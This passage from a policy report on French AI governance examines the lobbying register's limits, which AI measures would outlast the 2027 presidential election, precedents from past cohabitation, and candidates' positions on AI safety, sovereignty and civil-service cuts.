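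The register cannot show which adviser the company met, when they met or what either side said, because organisations declare only the type of official. The list of officials includes the President's staff but not the President. A company also does not have to count contacts that an official started. Macron's lunch in Évian and his meeting of 9 November therefore need not appear in the register, although the Élysée publicised both.

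The register is also slow and incomplete. According to CMS's *Interest representation and lobbying in France*, lobbying done in January 2026 will appear only in March 2027. The HATVP has proposed reports every six months instead. Of the 2,618 organisations due to report on 2023 by the end of March 2024, 59 per cent published a declaration, and the HATVP had to chase late declarations.

The European Commission provides better information about meeting dates than the French register does. Clément Pouré asked the Commission for the minutes of a meeting on 21 March 2025 between Mistral and the office of Stéphane Séjourné, the French commissioner, and of two meetings that October with other commissioners (Pouré, in *Meetings with Mistral AI*). He could name the day and most of the people present. The French register doesn't give enough detail for such a precise request, so a low number of entries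 for an AI company would not show that it had little contact with ministers or the Élysée.

### A few advisers, or Parliament and the public

Some people who work on AI policy think a small group should concentrate on the few advisers who prepare decisions. An organisation with a handful of staff can brief the SGDSN, the DGE and the President's diplomatic advisers, but not all 577 deputies. These advisers and officials need technical help, and they can act on France 2030 funding or an international declaration without a parliamentary vote. Talking to them privately also means a minister does not have to choose publicly between safety groups and Mistral.

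Others consider this approach fragile, because an adviser's promise may lapse when the adviser leaves. In 2025 the HATVP had a heavy workload checking moves between public and private jobs, which it linked partly to the rapid succession of governments since late 2024. A group that relied on one minister's staff in that period would have had to start again several times. Private access also favours whoever has the most to offer the government, and CeSIA cannot promise jobs or a French rival to OpenAI.

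Relying on officials alone is fragile for testing and liability, which need a law in Paris or Brussels that opponents will try to amend. For the evaluation budget, working with officials is a sensible start, since Parliament sees the figures only after the Prime Minister has fixed them, but political support would also help. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, has called for a public body that would test AI systems before release, as the medicines agency does for drugs, 24 Chasa reported. In December 2026 Lecornu needed Socialist abstentions to pass his budget, so ten million euros for evaluators would have been a cheap concession if the Socialists had asked for it.

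## What the 2027 presidential election could change

France will elect a new President on 18 April and 2 May 2027 (Moise, 2026, *Franța a stabilit datele alegerilor prezidențiale din 2027*). Emmanuel Macron cannot stand because the constitution allows only two consecutive terms. French AI policy has depended heavily on his interest in the subject since 2017 and has never been through a change of President.

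Macron, whose term ends in mid-May 2027, was still setting the direction of French AI policy in December 2026. On 2 December he brought more than 150 European companies to the Élysée for a meeting of Tech Creators, a new coalition of technology firms. The next day he told a business audience in Paris that Europe had no choice but to be in the race, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026).

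### What lasts if nobody acts

Most of the arrangements made since 2017 will continue until someone ends them. The table gives one example for each legal basis.

| Legal basis | Example | What happens by default | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential appointment | The President's special envoy for AI | The post ends with Macron's term | Nothing; a new President would have to renew it |
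| Decree | VIGINUM, the unit that tracks foreign digital interference | It continues | Another decree |
| Budget line | The 655 million euros for AI announced in June 2026 | The state honours signed contracts; the rest depends on later budgets | A decree cancelling credits, or a finance act |
| Statute | The 2024 offence of sharing sexual deepfakes | It stays in force | A vote in Parliament |
| EU regulation | The AI Act | It still applies, and the first delayed high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | A Commission proposal, then agreement between EU governments and the European Parliament |

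A new government could withdraw AI funding more easily than the table may suggest. The 655 million euros is meant for computing power, research and companies, according to Public Sénat's *IA : la France débloque 655 millions d’euros pour accélérer sa souveraineté numérique*. It comes from France 2030, so a new government could redirect whatever the state has not yet promised to a recipient. New governments do look for quick savings. In July 2017, two months after Macron took office, his first government cancelled about 3 billion euros of that year's spending by decree, including 850 million from the armed forces.

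A Prime Minister could close INESIA, the evaluation institute, with a few instructions to its members. Without such instructions, they would continue a programme that runs to the end of 2027. Most CIANum members' terms end in September 2027, so the next government will choose its own advisers soon after taking office.

The election puts pending bills at greater risk than laws already passed. A new President can dissolve the National Assembly, which cancels the bills pending there. The Senate could send its copyright bill to the new Assembly again, but deputies would have to start over. The rules that French regulators need to enforce the AI Act could also be cancelled if Parliament has not passed them by then.

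Some decisions with little legal protection will be hard to reverse in practice. The government is giving an assistant based on Mistral's models to about a million state employees, after a trial with 10,000. Extending it should cost around 700,000 euros, so a new government would save almost nothing by withdrawing it and would annoy the staff who rely on it. The domestic intelligence service has chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace the American data analysis firm Palantir, and going back to Palantir would mean another long change of software.

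### What Presidents kept in past cohabitations

The new President may lack a majority in the Assembly. If an opposing majority forms there, the President and the Prime Minister will have to share power, as happened under François Mitterrand in 1986–1988 and 1993–1995 and under Jacques Chirac in 1997–2002.

Presidents kept the most control over nuclear weapons. Mitterrand suspended nuclear tests in April 1992. Many in the conservative majority that took office in 1993 wanted to resume them, but the suspension held until Mitterrand left office. Chirac ended it within a month of succeeding him.

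Presidents and Prime Ministers shared other defence decisions. Mitterrand and his second conservative Prime Minister, Édouard Balladur, met ministers and generals in small councils on Bosnia and Rwanda. In 1999 Chirac and his Socialist Prime Minister, Lionel Jospin, agreed on France's part in the NATO air campaign over Kosovo. The budget also gave the Prime Minister influence over defence. In 1998 Jospin's government spent less on military equipment than the programming act passed under Chirac had planned.

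Both leaders wanted a visible role in foreign policy. Chirac, then Prime Minister, joined President Mitterrand at the 1986 G7 summit in Tokyo. Mitterrand had rejected Chirac's first choices for foreign and defence minister, and the two settled on less political figures.

The President and the Prime Minister went to European summits together and tried to present one position, while ministers handled the negotiations. In 1993, Balladur's government led the French effort to improve the farming terms of a world trade agreement. In June 1997, within weeks of taking office, Jospin said he would accept the euro's budget rules, which Chirac had already backed, only if Europe committed to growth and jobs. He got a resolution, but the rules did not change.

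During cohabitation, the Prime Minister ran domestic policy. When Mitterrand refused to sign the privatisation ordinances in July 1986, Chirac put the measures into a bill, and Parliament passed it within a month. The closest precedent for AI policy is the plan to bring France onto the internet, which Jospin announced in August 1997 and his government could launch without the President. An interministerial committee adopted it in January 1998, with measures to connect schools and put public services online.

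### How the two would divide AI

On this evidence, a President in cohabitation could still speak for France on AI at the G7, sign another declaration like the Paris Call and convene a defence council. The Prime Minister would control the national strategy, France 2030, the ministries and most of the instructions to French negotiators in Brussels.

The President would have less influence over the Paris Call than it seems, because carrying it out would take money and legislation that the President would no longer control. A successor could also keep France as a signatory without acting on the text.

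A defence council on AI would still matter for the armed forces, which the President commands. On civilian AI models, the President would be ordering ministers who owe their posts to the opposing camp, and they would probably carry out only what the Prime Minister had already accepted.

The President and the Prime Minister would be most likely to clash over EU law. Ministers vote on changes to the AI Act, but the President attends the summits where leaders set the EU's general direction. If one wanted compulsory outside testing and the other wanted exemptions for French companies, each could make a different case to other governments.

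The comparison with past cohabitations should be treated with caution. There have been only three, under two Presidents, and each Prime Minister had a working majority. The Assembly of December 2026 has no working majority, so a Prime Minister from it could take control of AI policy and then fail to pass a budget for it.

The timing also differs from that of past cohabitations, which began when a President already in office lost a legislative election. The deputies elected in 2024 can serve until 2029, but a President elected in May 2027 could dissolve the Assembly at once, and voters would elect a new one within 40 days. That election might produce a majority that supports the President, one opposed to the President, or another divided Assembly.

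AI also fits poorly into the old division of powers. The state owns France's nuclear weapons and the President alone can order their use, but American companies own most of the leading AI models, so the President has nothing comparable to command. The EU, which had no AI law when Chirac and Jospin shared power, now sets most of the binding rules.

### What the candidates say about AI safety

At least 30 people had declared their candidacy by early September 2026, according to Linternaute's *Candidats à la présidentielle 2027*. Each needs signatures from 500 elected officials to appear on the ballot. Marine Le Pen of the Rassemblement national (RN) declared her candidacy in July, after an appeal judgment left her able to stand, according to HeadTopics' *Candidats présidentielle 2027*.

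On 4 December she debated AI in Paris with Bruno Retailleau of the conservative Les Républicains, the former Prime Ministers Édouard Philippe and Gabriel Attal, and Raphaël Glucksmann, whom LCP described as the candidate of the Socialists and his own party, Place publique. Jean-Luc Mélenchon of La France insoumise (LFI) and David Lisnard, a conservative mayor, missed the debate because of other commitments.

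All five candidates agreed that cyberattacks were a threat, according to ABC Color's *El impulso a la IA a nivel europeo separa a Le Pen* (2026). But accounts of the debate and of their programmes mention no proposals on testing frontier models, reporting incidents or preventing loss of control. The same is true of Lisnard and of Marine Tondelier, the leader of the Greens. The full programmes may contain such a measure, especially Retailleau's, which has 56 pages on AI, but none of these candidates has made the safety of frontier models a campaign theme.

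Mélenchon has come closest. He wants a public authority to check and authorise high-risk AI systems, according to Linternaute's *Suppression de fonctionnaires, budget géant, écologie… Les programmes des candidats*. It is unclear whether "high-risk" covers frontier models or only sensitive uses such as recruitment. Either way, the plan would need a statute and might conflict with the AI Act.

Other figures on the left have gone further than Glucksmann. At a party debate in Marseille in September, Socialist leader Olivier Faure called for an international scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, regular summits to set common rules, and an authority to assess risks. Manuel Bompard of LFI also wanted international regulation and, according to Regards' *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*, criticised France for staying out of a UN working group of about twenty countries. He may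 have meant the Finnish and Norwegian call.

Philippe wants to ban AI for pupils before secondary school. This education policy would not address dangerous capabilities in AI models.

Retailleau's plans could reduce safeguards. He wants exemptions of two or three years from the AI Act and the EU's data protection rules, so that European companies can train models to compete with American and Chinese ones. Politis' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στην κάλπη του 2027* described this as a temporary suspension of both laws for training. It is unclear from either account whether the exemptions would cover the AI Act's safety tests for the most powerful models. A French President could not grant such an exemption, and the Commission could still fine a developer that relied on one.

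### Sovereignty, jobs and investment

The candidates have been much more specific about who supplies AI and what it could save. The table also uses Linternaute's *Débat de la présidentielle sur l'IA* (2026) and *Faire de l'IA un véritable enjeu pour la présidentielle* (2026), an op-ed by Dulin, an executive at a company that sells AI to the defence industry.

| Candidate | Sovereignty and EU rules | Civil service | Investment and organisation |
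|---|---|---|---|
| Le Pen (RN) | A national route; accepts joint projects but objects to the volume of EU rules | No cuts linked to AI | A state fund open to savers, and French chip production |
| Retailleau (Les Républicains) | A European market that supports large European firms | 300,000 posts saved, half of them moved to front-line work | A full ministry for AI |
| Philippe (Horizons) | European cooperation on infrastructure | 250,000 fewer posts over five years | Special zones for data centres, and 100,000 engineers trained a year |
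| Attal (Renaissance) | A smaller group of willing EU countries | 100,000 fewer posts | 200 billion euros over ten years, half of it public |
| Glucksmann (Place publique, Socialists) | More EU powers, and preference for European suppliers | No cuts; more time with the public | A European "Manhattan project", and social contributions from AI |
| Mélenchon (LFI) | A moratorium on "non-sovereign" data centres | AI to make work less arduous | Industrial planning |

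Attal has complained the most about how little the campaign discusses AI. In November he called it "staggering" and argued that in five years it would be too late for France to build leading models, according to Boursorama's *Attal juge "sidérant" le peu de place de l'IA dans la présidentielle*. Retailleau (2026), in *Sur l’IA, nous avons une fenêtre de tir de deux ans*, gave France only two years. Attal had also objected at the employers' debate in August, after an hour and three quarters, that the seven candidates had barely mentioned AI. FrenchWeb, in *Présidentielle 2027*, considered this slightly unfair because technology had come up in discussions of wages, energy and public purchasing. Tondelier, for example, had linked public research to low-carbon materials.

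The far-right party Reconquête has the most drastic plan for the civil service. Its representative in Marseille, Sarah Knafo, said AI could let the state do without 800,000 civil servants.

These promises would need different kinds of approval. A President with a friendly Prime Minister could create Retailleau's ministry by decree in the first days of the term. Attal's plan implies 10 billion euros of public money a year, twice what the AI Commission recommended in 2024, and Parliament would have to authorise it in successive budgets. Parliament would also have to vote on the contribution Glucksmann wants from AI companies. Only he proposed one in the December debate, and the others said it would leave France further behind.

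Support for French or European suppliers is the part of current policy that the election is least likely to change. In June 2026, after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, Mélenchon, Attal, Philippe, Retailleau and the RN's Jordan Bardella all warned about dependence on the United States, as Journal du Net's *France 2030* reported. They disagree on whether independence should be French or European, and on how much regulation is compatible with it.

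Some of the people who made the current policy may also stay on. *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a special issue on AI by Philippe's party, Horizons, lists Clara Chappaz and Anne Le Hénanff, the last two long-serving ministers for AI, along with Philippe Aghion, who co-chaired the AI Commission, and Renaud Vedel, a former national coordinator. Taking part does not commit them to a candidate, but few people in France have run AI policy, and any new President will need some of them.
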